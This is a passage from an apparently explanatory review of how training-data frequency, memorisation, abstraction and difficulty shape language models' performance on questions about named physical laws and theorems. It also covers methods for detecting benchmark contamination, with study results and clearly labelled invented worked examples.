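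In 717 of the 720 investigations, the agent proposed at least one set of equations. The first set matched a named law in 189 of these (26%), and at least one set matched in 449 (63%). The comparison was generous because it ignored constants and differences in notation, and the list of laws included very simple ones such as exponential decay.

A human scientist might also try a known law first, so doing so is not a mistake. It matters more that agents usually abandoned the law when it didn't fit. In 360 investigations, the agent fitted a named law but ended with equations that matched no named law, and in 267 of these the final equations fitted the agent's data better than the named law did.

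Only 68 final answers matched a named law. Half of these matched a linear law, and 17 of those 34 succeeded. Of the 34 that matched a nonlinear law, only 2 (6%) succeeded, compared with 35% of all other final answers. Sticking with a familiar nonlinear law was associated with failure but may not have caused it, because an agent that couldn't find the right equations might have settled for a known law.

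Ji and colleagues also checked whether the agents had failed because their data were inadequate. For each of the 490 failures, they fitted the constants in the true equations to the data the agent had collected. The fitted equations passed the final tests in 268 cases (55%). In another 180, they passed only if the fitting software started from the true constants. In most failures, the agent therefore had enough data to identify the right equations but proposed the wrong ones.

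In another control, four agents attempted 18 systems again with all the hidden quantities made visible. They solved 17 of the 72 cases, up from 8. Hiding the quantities accounted for some of the difficulty, but most attempts failed even with the quantities visible. These controls don't show how much easier the systems would have been if their equations were famous.

### Replacing real facts with invented ones

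In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) changed the facts in a text instead of a formula. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each introduction with invented names, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version consistent, so if a text reported 14 casualties, with 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

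Most questions require the model to extract a fact from the text or reason about what it says. Others ask for something the text doesn't contain, and the right response is to decline. A model that relied only on the text should do equally well on both versions, but all nine models did worse on the invented one. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Real facts | Invented facts | Fall (percentage points) |
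|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 3.38 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.34 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 2.83 |

The study's largest fall, 15.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 24.8), was for one small model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, on questions that required inference other than arithmetic or dates and whose answers changed with the facts. The overall falls are smaller and more representative, but still important for strong models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 4.33% to 7.70%.

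Longer reasoning did not remove the fall. For GPT-OSS-20B, the fall was 3.10 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.36 at the highest. McCoy and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning greatly reduced the effect of frequency on tasks such as forming acronyms.

Only 1.0–3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented texts matched the answer from the real text. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that models rarely repeat a memorised answer instead of reasoning.

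This result does not rule out that memory raised the scores on the real texts, for example by confirming an answer the model had read or worked out. That help would disappear in the invented texts. With all the names replaced, little in them would prompt a model to recall the Apollo programme, so there is no reason to expect real facts, such as a date from Apollo, among its wrong answers. The altered gravitation question, by contrast, still names the force, which could lead the model to recite the familiar formula.

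To help explain the fall, one of two controls uses questions that have the same answer in both versions, even though the facts around it change. If invented texts were harder to read, scores on these questions should fall too. But only three of the nine models did significantly worse on the reasoning questions of this kind. Harder reading is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although these questions may also have been easier for other reasons.

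The other control replaced only some of the facts, so that a text could make a false claim about a real person or place. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced facts rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Half-altered texts contradict a model's stored knowledge the most, so this pattern suggests that the contradictions themselves cause errors.

### Separating familiarity from difficulty

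An altered formula can be harder to use even for a model with no memory of the original. Calculating 4^1.5 takes more work than calculating 4², for instance. To measure this extra difficulty, a researcher could make the same change to a law that the model has never encountered. The accuracies here are invented:

| | Exponent 2 | Exponent 1.5 | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of gravitation | 95% | 70% | 25 |
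| Invented force | 88% | 80% | 8 |

The model has not memorised the invented force, so the 8-point fall for that force measures the difficulty of the new exponent. The other 25 − 8 = 17 points of the fall for gravitation combine two effects of familiarity. With an exponent of 2, familiarity with gravitation raises the score by 95 − 88 = 7 points. With an exponent of 1.5, it lowers the score by 80 − 70 = 10 points, because the altered law conflicts with the one the model has memorised.

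The separation would be imperfect because inverse-square laws are common in physics, so an exponent of 2 would seem natural even for an invented force. None of the benchmarks above seems to include all four conditions. In NewtonBench, for example, every task would fall under the condition with an altered familiar law.

Conflict with known physics doesn't always cause errors. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three imaginary worlds. In the simplest, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. The study reports a gap between how well the models judged the direction of an effect and how well they calculated its size, but not in the simplest world. It ran only five trials per model in each world, 45 in total, which is too few to estimate reliably how often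 conflict causes errors.

To connect these tests with web frequency, a researcher could run the four-way comparison on many laws and check whether the effect of familiarity rises with concept frequency. If memorisation explains why models do better on common laws, the effect should be larger for Ohm's law than for the Righi–Leduc effect. If common laws are easier, models should still do better on them after the alteration, and the effect of familiarity should be about the same for both.

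## Frequency, abstraction level and difficulty in questions about named laws

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of whether frequency helps models answer questions about named laws. Such a test would compare the hit counts of many laws with a model's accuracy on each. It would also record each question's abstraction level and difficulty, since either could produce the same correlation.

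### The closest direct evidence

The closest work is in an appendix to *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023). In April 2023 the researchers recruited volunteers, mainly through university mathematics departments, to prove theorems with help from InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4. The theorems came from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, and ranged from famous results to obscure exercises. The volunteers rated each reply from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness, and the researchers compared these ratings with the number of Google results for the theorem's name. They found no significant Pearson correlation, and none above 0.2.

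This is only weak evidence against a frequency effect. The study received 25 entries, each covering about three conversations, which gives roughly 26 conversations per model. With 26 independent observations, a correlation must reach about 0.39 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Helping with a proof also takes much more than recalling a theorem. The researchers did not record abstraction level, but they asked volunteers beforehand how confident they were of solving the problem alone, and these ratings could have served as a rough measure of difficulty.

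Bombieri and colleagues counted search hits for catalogue numbers, and *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) counted Google results for academic papers' titles and authors. One search, for "Is this tragic or comic" by H. White, returned 49,300,000 results, although the paper had no citations. Short titles match unrelated pages, so the researchers dropped the fifth of papers with the highest counts in each citation group. Many laws have even shorter names, but dropping those with the highest counts would remove the most famous laws along with the false matches.

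The theorem names that Li and colleagues collected can't replace a web count either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed Brouwer's fixed-point theorem 5,008 times, and the Pythagorean theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems 4,994 times each, although the Pythagorean theorem must be far more common on the web than Brouwer's. The model probably included all four in nearly every usable list, so the totals can't be used to rank the most famous theorems.

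There is better evidence that a concept's popularity tracks its frequency in training text. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the popularity of 525 concepts with their counts in the Pile and found a rank correlation of 0.814. Its examples include Wikipedia and a video game, so the result may not hold for laws. The game's name, "Dark Souls (video game)", appeared only 49 times, probably because few people write it with the brackets. A search for "Stokes' law (fluids)" would miss most mentions of that law for the same reason.

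### Two senses of abstraction

A study needs to record two kinds of abstraction separately, the generality of the law and the question's distance from the law's textbook statement, because only the second depends on the question. For example, Newton's second law is more general than Stokes' law, however the question is worded.

Psychologists also call words like "justice" abstract because they name nothing that people can see or touch. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared the properties that 21 models listed for such words with those that human volunteers listed. The correlations were at most 0.38, but they measure the models' resemblance to people rather than their accuracy, so they are little evidence about questions on physical laws.

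General laws tend to be frequent because they come up in more courses and more kinds of problem. This link is strong in the topics that Smith and colleagues used for their references, which form six groups of four, ordered from broad to specific. One group runs from energy (8,631,334 works) through renewable energy (501,950) and rural electrification (9,391) to mini-grid electrification (747). Within each group, the number of works falls at every level, except that climate change has more works than the broader topic of environmental science. Across all six groups, every second-level topic has more works than any third-level topic, and every third-level topic has more than any fourth-level topic.

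Distance from the textbook has no such natural link with frequency, but test writers can create one. If they consider "State Ohm's law" too easy, they may ask hard questions about famous laws and simple ones about obscure laws, which would hide some of the benefit of frequency. Questions taken from textbooks could have the opposite bias, since elementary books use common laws in one-step problems and advanced books use rare laws in long derivations.

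### How generality can imitate a frequency effect

In a hypothetical example, a researcher tests a model with one question about each of 100 general and 100 specific laws. Eighty of the general laws are frequent on the web, compared with 20 of the specific ones. The model correctly answers 90% of the questions about general laws and 60% of those about specific laws, and within each group its accuracy is the same for frequent and infrequent laws.

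| | Frequent laws | Rare laws |
|---|---|---|
| General | 80 laws, 90% correct | 20 laws, 90% correct |
| Specific | 20 laws, 60% correct | 80 laws, 60% correct |
| All | 84% correct | 66% correct |

The totals in the last row are weighted averages:

frequent: (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.84
rare: (20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.66

Frequent laws appear to have an advantage of 18 percentage points, although frequency has no effect. A significance test would not reveal the mistake. With two groups of 100, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so the researcher would correctly conclude that the gap is real but could still be wrong about its cause.

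Stratifying by level of generality solves the problem here. The researcher compares frequent and rare laws only within the same level, by reading across each of the first two rows of the table. The difference is zero in both rows.

Researchers must judge which laws are general, and a few mistakes matter a great deal. Suppose a researcher puts a random 10% of the laws in the wrong group. The laws labelled general then include 74 frequent ones (2 of them really specific) and 26 rare ones (8 of them really specific). The model gets 89.2% of the frequent ones right and 80.8% of the rare ones. The laws labelled specific show the same gap of 8.4 points. Nearly half of the false effect remains after stratification, so a small remaining advantage for frequent laws would be poor evidence of memorisation.

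### A regression with frequency, abstraction and difficulty

With more than two or three categories, stratifying soon leaves too few laws in each. A logistic regression can use all the laws at once:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁F + b₂A + b₃D

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, F is the logarithm of the hit count, A is the abstraction level and D is the difficulty. The coefficient b₁ estimates the effect of frequency when abstraction and difficulty stay the same.

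In the invented example, let F be 1 for frequent laws and 0 for rare ones, let A be 1 for specific laws and 0 for general ones, and leave out difficulty. With F as the only term in the regression, b₁ is 0.99, so the odds of a correct answer are 2.7 times as high for frequent laws as for rare ones. When the regression also includes A, b₁ falls to 0 and b₂ is −1.79.

A real study should split A into two terms, one for the generality of the law and one for the question's distance from the textbook. It should also let the effect of frequency vary with that distance, because a question that supplies the formula depends much less on recall. The analysis should group questions by law, since all questions about one law share a single hit count. For example, ten questions on each of 200 laws give 2,000 answers but only 200 observations of frequency.

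Difficulty needs to be measured independently of the tested model's scores. *TheoremBench* (2026), a benchmark of formal proofs, estimates it partly from the length of a proof and the number of earlier results it uses. The physics equivalent might be the number of steps in a worked solution. Human scores are less suitable because students have practised Ohm's law far more than the Righi–Leduc effect, so controlling for those scores could remove some of the effect of frequency.

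The terms can also be too entangled to separate. If the other terms explain a share R² of the variation in F, the uncertainty in b₁ grows by a factor of roughly

1 / √(1 − R²)

In the invented example, frequency and generality have a correlation of 0.6, so R² is 0.36 and the factor is 1.25, which is acceptable. If 98 of the general laws were frequent and 98 of the specific ones were rare, the factor would be 3.6, and the estimate would depend on the four exceptions. If every general law were frequent and every specific one rare, no calculation could separate the two effects, however many questions the model answered.

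The topics chosen by Smith and colleagues are close to that limit. If the levels are numbered from 1 to 4, with environmental science as the broadest topic in its group, level explains about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of works. In a regression that included both, the standard error of each effect would be about 2.5 times as large as if the two were uncorrelated. With only 24 topics, such a regression could easily fail to distinguish an effect of frequency from an effect of specificity.

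To solve this problem, the researcher needs specific laws that are common on the web, such as Hooke's law for springs, and general laws that are rare there, such as Onsager's reciprocal relations, which link flows of heat, charge and matter but seldom appear in school textbooks. Adding more laws of the usual kinds would not solve it.

Another approach is to match the questions in advance. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that language models will do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex frequent ones. Laws of physics that share a mathematical form are well suited to testing this. In Ohm's law, current equals voltage divided by resistance. Darcy's law, which describes water seeping through sand, can be written so that flow equals pressure difference divided by resistance. A question about either law could require dividing 12 by 4, so a difference in accuracy could not come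 from the arithmetic.

### Why school level is not difficulty

School level is a tempting measure of difficulty because textbooks already provide it. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset*, took 8,284 problems from more than 100 textbooks, translated each between English and Chinese, and sorted them into four levels. These are the scores of four of the 23 models on the 2,000 test questions:

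| Model | High school | High-school Olympiad | University, other subjects | University, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.5% | 71.8% | 73.1% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3% | 59.7% | 67.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.1% | 43.4% | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.5% | 60.6% | 56.0% | 41.0% |

Of the 23 models, 21 did worse on the Olympiad problems than on university problems for students of other subjects. Olympiad problems mostly rely on laws that every physics pupil learns, such as conservation of momentum, but combine them in unexpected ways. These laws should therefore have high hit counts even though the questions are hard. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues think the models have the broad knowledge that the university problems require but lack the reasoning for the Olympiad ones.

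The size of the difference is uncertain. The percentages imply that the test had about 196 Olympiad questions and 418 questions for university students of other subjects. DeepSeek-R1's gap of 7.8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap of 19.8 points is too large to be chance. The agreement between models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all answered the same questions.

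The models tended to do badly on thermodynamics. For example, o3 scored 56.5% on it, compared with 66.75% on electromagnetism. The researchers suggest that thermodynamics is more advanced and that the training data may contain less of it. As with the results by law, the results by subject cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

Experts also examined 100 wrong answers from Grok 3 and attributed nearly 60% to gaps in physics knowledge. This category includes mistakes such as ignoring friction when it matters, which a model could make even if it had memorised every relevant formula, so recall may not have been the main problem.

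These scores are well out of date. On *Physics* (2025), a separate university-level benchmark with almost the same name, DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4%, which is close enough to the maximum that a new study would need harder questions.

### The same concepts further from the textbook

When two questions test the same concept, the concept's frequency cannot explain a difference in accuracy between them. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) introduces PhysiCo, a benchmark that asks different questions about each of 52 common concepts from high-school physics, such as gravity, inertia and buoyancy. The title refers to the idea that language models repeat likely words without understanding them.

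The researchers first tested whether the models could identify and describe the concepts. Asked which of four concepts matched a Wikipedia definition with the name hidden, GPT-3.5 scored 97.3% and GPT-4 scored 95.0%. Human reviewers found no errors in the descriptions either model wrote. The definitions were probably in the training data, so these tasks require little more than recall.

In the harder task, models receive three pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after", and choose which of four concepts the pairs illustrate. A pair for gravity might show an object falling. Annotators drew some grids for the benchmark and took others from ARC, an existing set of visual puzzles. Some models received the grids as images and others as tables of numbers.

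| | Grids drawn for PhysiCo | Grids from ARC |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 77.8% |
| o3-mini, numbers | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o, images | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, numbers | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

On the grids drawn for PhysiCo, the best models trailed people by more than 40 percentage points. The concepts and their hit counts were the same as in the task with definitions, so frequency cannot explain why the models did worse on the grids. A high hit count therefore does not guarantee that a model can recognise the concept in an unfamiliar form.

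It is less clear that the models failed to understand the physics, because they also had to read the grids and guess what the annotator had in mind. To test whether GPT-4o could read the grids, the researchers asked it to describe the objects in 60 pairs of grids and what had changed. It was right for 86.7% of the pairs, which the researchers take as evidence that the format was not the main problem. But each question has three pairs, and if errors are independent, GPT-4o would read all three correctly only about 65% of the time (0.867³). Misreading could therefore account for part of the gap.

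Training models on similar grids did not help, which supports the researchers' interpretation. However, DeepSeek-R1 did much better on the ARC grids because it looked for exact rules, which those puzzles have and most of the other grids lack. This strategy may partly explain its low score on the other grids. The tested models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the 40-point gap should not serve as an estimate for current models.

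In *TREAT*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) varied how far the statements of named theorems were from their textbook form. They rewrote each theorem's central condition in an equivalent form and asked models to name the theorem. For example, a ≤ b can become "there is a number s ≥ 0 such that b = a + s", and F = 0 can become |F|² = 0. They used 160 theorems that all six models reported knowing, with six rewritten versions of each. The models could also answer that no theorem matched.

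| Model | Named a theorem | Named the right theorem | Share of named theorems that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.2% | 60.7% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 52.5% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 62.0% | 52.8% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 13.4% | 11.2% | 83% |

Even the best model failed to identify almost 40% of the rewritten theorems. Much of the difference between models comes from how often they named a theorem. GPT-OSS 120B had by far the lowest score because it rarely named one, but when it did, it was right more often than GPT-5.4 Pro.

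Selecting theorems familiar to every model was a sensible way to limit the effect of familiarity, but Mazdarani and Toxtli relied on the models' self-reports. They did not score the same task with the standard conditions, so their results don't show how much of the failure came from the rewriting. Some rewritten conditions may also fit more than one theorem.

Even so, this benchmark may be the easiest starting point for the missing direct test. The questions and a record of the correct answers are public, and each question is labelled by type of rewriting. A researcher would only need to add 160 hit counts and a measure of difficulty. Theorems that all six models know are probably fairly common, so the correlation with frequency might be weaker than in a wider selection.

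### Popular answer options

In a multiple-choice test, a model can score higher on frequent laws than on rare ones without knowing them any better. Suppose it knows the answers to half the questions in each group and otherwise picks the most famous option. It would get every question right when the most famous option was correct, but only half of them right when it was not. Frequent laws are more likely to be the most famous option, so accuracy would rise with frequency.

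Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested whether models behave this way. They took 12,210 general-knowledge questions, had GPT-4o propose 20 wrong answers to each, and used Wikipedia page views to measure the popularity of every answer. They then made several versions of each question with the same correct answer but different wrong ones. These are some of the accuracies on 874 questions from one source:

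| Model | Random wrong answers | More popular wrong answers | Less popular wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong answers lowered the two stronger models' accuracy by about 6 to 7 percentage points. This is the study's best evidence of a popularity effect, because the questions and correct answers stayed the same. The smaller models did no worse, and Gemma 2 9B did better. Abdallah and colleagues explain that very famous names can be easy to rule out if they have little to do with the question. The last column probably understates the benefit of a popular correct answer, because questions without enough less popular wrong answers kept their randomly chosen ones.

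The study's headline figures are much more dramatic but less informative. When the test used only wrong options that were more popular than the right one, the rank correlation between correctness and the popularity of the chosen option reached −0.89 for one model. Even random guessing would produce a strongly negative correlation under that design. The same design explains why 99.8% of the wrong answers chosen in a follow-up test were more popular than the right one.

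The choice among the wrong answers is a fairer test. In this version, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose one of the two most popular options 66.0% of the time. It got 68.9% of the questions wrong, so spreading those errors evenly over the three wrong answers would have given 45.9%. The difference suggests a real preference for the most famous names. Puzzlingly, the same model showed no such preference when the wrong answers were random, choosing one of the two most popular options 49.9% of the time.

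Abdallah and colleagues also argue that the models' errors were often not due to a lack of knowledge. About 29% of the errors with popular wrong answers were on questions that the same model answered correctly when the wrong answers were less popular. But the three smaller models in the table answered 31% to 45% of all questions correctly in that easier version, so a similar share of the errors would become correct answers even if a model's choices in the two versions were unrelated.

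Popular options might also attract models because they are more plausible. To test this, the researchers compared popularity with GPT-4o's plausibility ratings and found rank correlations of only 0.19 to 0.23. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) found no significant correlation between popularity and plausibility, but found that models tend to produce popular candidate answers first. A preference for famous names may therefore also affect questions without options.

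The researchers also tested page views as a measure of familiarity. For each name, they calculated the average log-probability that a model gave its tokens without the question. This is equivalent to perplexity, except that a higher value means a more predictable name. Its rank correlation with page views averaged 0.70 across 22 open models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation rose steadily with model size, from 0.51 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.85 at 32 billion. Page views therefore seem to be a better guide to familiarity in larger models than in smaller ones. This does not show that they measure training frequency equally well, because a name's probability depends on more than exposure.

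Most of the questions ask for people, places and similar names, so the size of the effect for physical laws is unknown. Researchers testing named laws can largely avoid the problem by choosing wrong options with about as many page views as the correct one. If the answer is "Righi–Leduc effect", "Nernst effect" and "Ettingshausen effect" would be suitable wrong options, but "Ohm's law" would be too well known. Researchers could also drop the options and ask for a number with its unit, so that the model has no famous name to choose.

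## Whether a frequent concept means a contaminated benchmark

Counting the pages that mention a concept cannot show whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data, so a researcher who suspects a leak has to look for the questions themselves.

### Name search and question search

A search for "Ohm's law" counts pages about a topic, while a search for "a 4-ohm resistor with 12 volts across it" looks for one question. Either search can succeed without the other, which gives four combinations:

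| | Question in the training data | Question not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent concept (Ohm's law) | The 12-volt question, with its answer, in a forum post | A circuit problem that a teacher wrote after the model's training ended |
| Rare concept (Righi–Leduc effect) | A question about the effect in a public benchmark file | A question that a specialist wrote for a private exam |

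A concept's hit count measures how common the concept is, but it barely changes when a benchmark question leaks. In the invented table of five effects, Ohm's law has 10,000,000 hits. If 20 websites copied the 12-volt question, the count would rise by at most 0.0002%, far less than the error in a search engine's estimate. Common topics probably have more practice questions online, so a leak may be somewhat more likely when the count is high, but the count can't show whether a particular question leaked. Similarly, in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, a book's popularity made little difference once the number of copies was equal.

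Real benchmarks fill all four cells. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, could recite 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 34.6% of GPQA, which covers specialised science. The problems in AIME 2026, an American mathematics contest, use common school topics, but they are newer than all seven models in *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026). *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses invented tasks whose answers depend on made-up keys that no earlier training text could have explained.

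### A web search for MMLU questions

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* audited MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by searching the web for its questions. The researchers sampled nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and entered the first 150 characters of each into the search service Tavily. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the snippets of the top five results and those snippets contained the correct answer word for word. They flagged 71 questions, or 13.8%.

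This is the share of MMLU questions that appeared in five snippets at the time of the audit. It can't be the share on the web, because the whole test set has been public for years.

Results for single subjects are very uncertain. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, but that is six of nine questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 88%.

The audit also estimates that contamination added 5.4 percentage points to accuracy in science subjects. This is not a measurement. The researchers multiplied reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4:

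0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4 = 0.054

The formula would give the same gain for a model that had never trained on any of the questions, as long as its accuracy was 74%.

A better method is to compare a model's accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) did this after searching for the questions of six benchmarks with Bing and Common Crawl, which flagged 1% to 47% of each benchmark's questions. Models generally did significantly better on the flagged questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but there was little difference on MMLU. Nobody can now repeat the original search because Microsoft has closed Bing's API.

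### Guessing hidden text

The audit's much higher figure, 72.5%, comes from a behavioural probe. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which hides part of a test question and asks the model to restore it. The audit hid either one wrong answer option or the longest content word in the question. It flagged a question if the model restored at least half the words of the hidden option or the exact hidden word.

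Averaged over six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Restored the hidden option exactly | 14.2% |
| Restored at least half of the option's words | 45.8% |
| Restored the hidden word exactly | 47.4% |
| Flagged by either test | 72.5% |

Knowledge of the subject is often enough to pass. In "the current through a 4-ohm ____ with 12 volts across it", anyone who has studied circuits would guess "resistor". If the hidden option is "4 amperes", a guess of "6 amperes" gets one word of two right and meets the 50% threshold. The audit compares its results with the success rates of random guesses, about 5% for half an option and nearly zero for a word, but informed guesses succeed more often.

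Deng and colleagues removed questions with mathematical symbols, true-or-false options or options that resembled each other, whereas the audit describes no such filter. On the remaining MMLU questions, GPT-4 restored 57% of the hidden options exactly and Llama 2 13B restored none. When they trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, its rate rose to nearly 100%. The probe therefore responds to real leaks, but it may also respond to other things. Deng and colleagues consider it less reliable than searching the training text.

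New questions provide a direct check for false alarms, where a test flags a question that the model has not trained on. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) generated questions from textbooks and hid one wrong option in each. Three leading models still restored a small percentage of the hidden options exactly, perhaps because some sets of options follow a pattern. The percentage was much higher on older public benchmarks, so the probe may well detect some exposure. The audit has no such control group, so it is impossible to tell how much of its 72.5% comes from leaks.

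The probe can also miss leaks. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) tried a version of it on models contaminated with translated test questions. The success rates were too low and too similar to show which models were contaminated.

DeepSeek-R1's results suggest a fault in the audit. The model restored at least half of the hidden option for 76.6% of questions, the highest rate of the six models, but never restored an option or a word exactly. It also answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly in another part of the audit, little better than guessing, although it solved most of the high-school problems in the PHYSICS dataset. The researchers see this pattern as "distributed memorization", in which the model stores the ideas of a question but not its wording. A simpler explanation is that their software misread the model's long answers. Leaving DeepSeek-R1 out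 changes the overall rate only slightly, to 71.7%.

### Why science ranked highest

Science, technology, engineering and mathematics subjects came first on both the web search and the option probe:

| Category | Questions | Flagged by web search | At least half of hidden option restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 171 | 18.1% | 55.9% |
| Professional | 126 | 12.7% | 44.8% |
| Social sciences | 99 | 12.1% | 39.1% |
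| Humanities | 117 | 10.3% | 38.0% |

The researchers treat the match between the two rankings as independent evidence of contamination. They point out that the most contaminated subjects have many lecture notes, textbooks and practice questions online. But science questions also use standard phrases and have options such as numbers with the same unit, which are easy to find in a search and easy to guess. The way science questions are written could therefore explain both rankings.

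The evidence for the ranking is also weak. The search flagged 31 of the 171 science questions and 40 of the other 342. A gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, even if the nine questions in each subject were independent. Comparing individual questions would be more informative than comparing categories. If the probe detects leaks, models should restore hidden text more often in the 71 questions the search flagged than in the other 442.

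### What rewording changed

In another of the audit's experiments, GPT-4o rewrote 100 MMLU questions from six subjects in two ways. One version used entirely different wording, and the other described the key people or things instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones.

Some of these changes had nothing to do with contamination. Llama 3.3 70B lost 13.6 percentage points on the reworded questions, but GPT-4o gained 8.9, which memorising the originals can't explain. GPT-4o wrote the reworded questions, which may have made them easier for it than for the other models.

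The researchers say that all three experiments rank the categories in the same order, but the rewording experiment gives a different order. Scores fell furthest in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, compared with 13.5 for computer science, 8.3 for biology and 5.1 for mathematics. The researchers link the falls in law and ethics to the web search by citing high rates for accounting and philosophy. However, the subjects they reworded were professional law and moral scenarios, and neither is in their list of the 15 most contaminated.

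Even the average fall is uncertain. For the indirect questions, it is 7.0 points in the results by model but 11.5 in the results by subject, although both summarise the same answers.

### Overlap in vocabulary

Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, measured how closely the vocabulary of training text matches that of a benchmark. They trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on samples from four collections of web text and tested them on ten benchmarks. Their measure is

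H = −Σ P_test(w) log P_train(w)

where P_test(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P_train(w) is the same share for the training text. A lower H means that the training text uses the benchmark's words more often. These are results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Training text | ARC-Easy (school science): H | Score | HellaSwag (everyday situations): H | Score | BLiMP (grammar): H | Score |
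|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 65.9% | 11.20 | 40.2% | 12.87 | 80.9% |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 63.2% | 11.06 | 40.8% | 12.42 | 61.0% |
| C4 | 11.65 | 54.6% | 11.04 | 41.3% | 12.66 | 80.5% |

On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the collection with the lowest H gave the highest score, though a different collection came first each time. This pattern did not hold on BLiMP, and H also did not explain scores on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. On MMLU, the same model scored between 23.4% and 25.9%, no better than guessing, so the order of the scores means little.

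Chung and Kim conclude that many benchmarks resemble the training text more than people assume. That is a reasonable reading, but it is not evidence of leaked questions. H ignores word order, so scrambling every sentence in the training text would leave it unchanged. Even a complete leak would barely change H, because MMLU has 14,042 test questions, and at 100 words each they would make up less than 0.02% of even the smallest training set in the study. But a larger share of science pages could lower H considerably, even if none of them contained a test question.

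### How densely training text surrounds a question

Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, compared whole passages instead of single words. They used software that turns each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The density around a test question q is

density(q) = (1/n) Σ K(xᵢ, q)

where n is the number of training passages and K is close to 1 for a passage xᵢ near the question and close to 0 for a distant one.

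In a test of the measure, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU practice data mixed with either exact copies or paraphrases of 1,000 test questions raised both the density around those questions and the model's accuracy on them. With exact copies, the leaked questions were easy to separate from the rest. The effect was much weaker in ordinary pretraining data. For Pythia 6.9B, density did not predict the probability the model assigned to the text of MMLU questions, and it only slightly predicted the probability assigned to the correct answers.

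The measure blurs leaked and similar text because it adds them together. With a common choice of K, a passage at distance d contributes

K = exp(−d² / 2h²)

where h sets how far the measure reaches. An exact copy of the 12-volt question contributes 1. Suppose an ordinary textbook passage on Ohm's law lies at a distance of 0.3. If h is 0.1, the value that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used to pick out leaks, the passage contributes 0.011, so about 90 such passages count as much as one leaked copy. If h is 0.5, their setting for pretraining data, it contributes 0.84, and two passages outweigh the copy. A concept as common as Ohm's law could therefore have a high density without any leak.

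### The same task in other words

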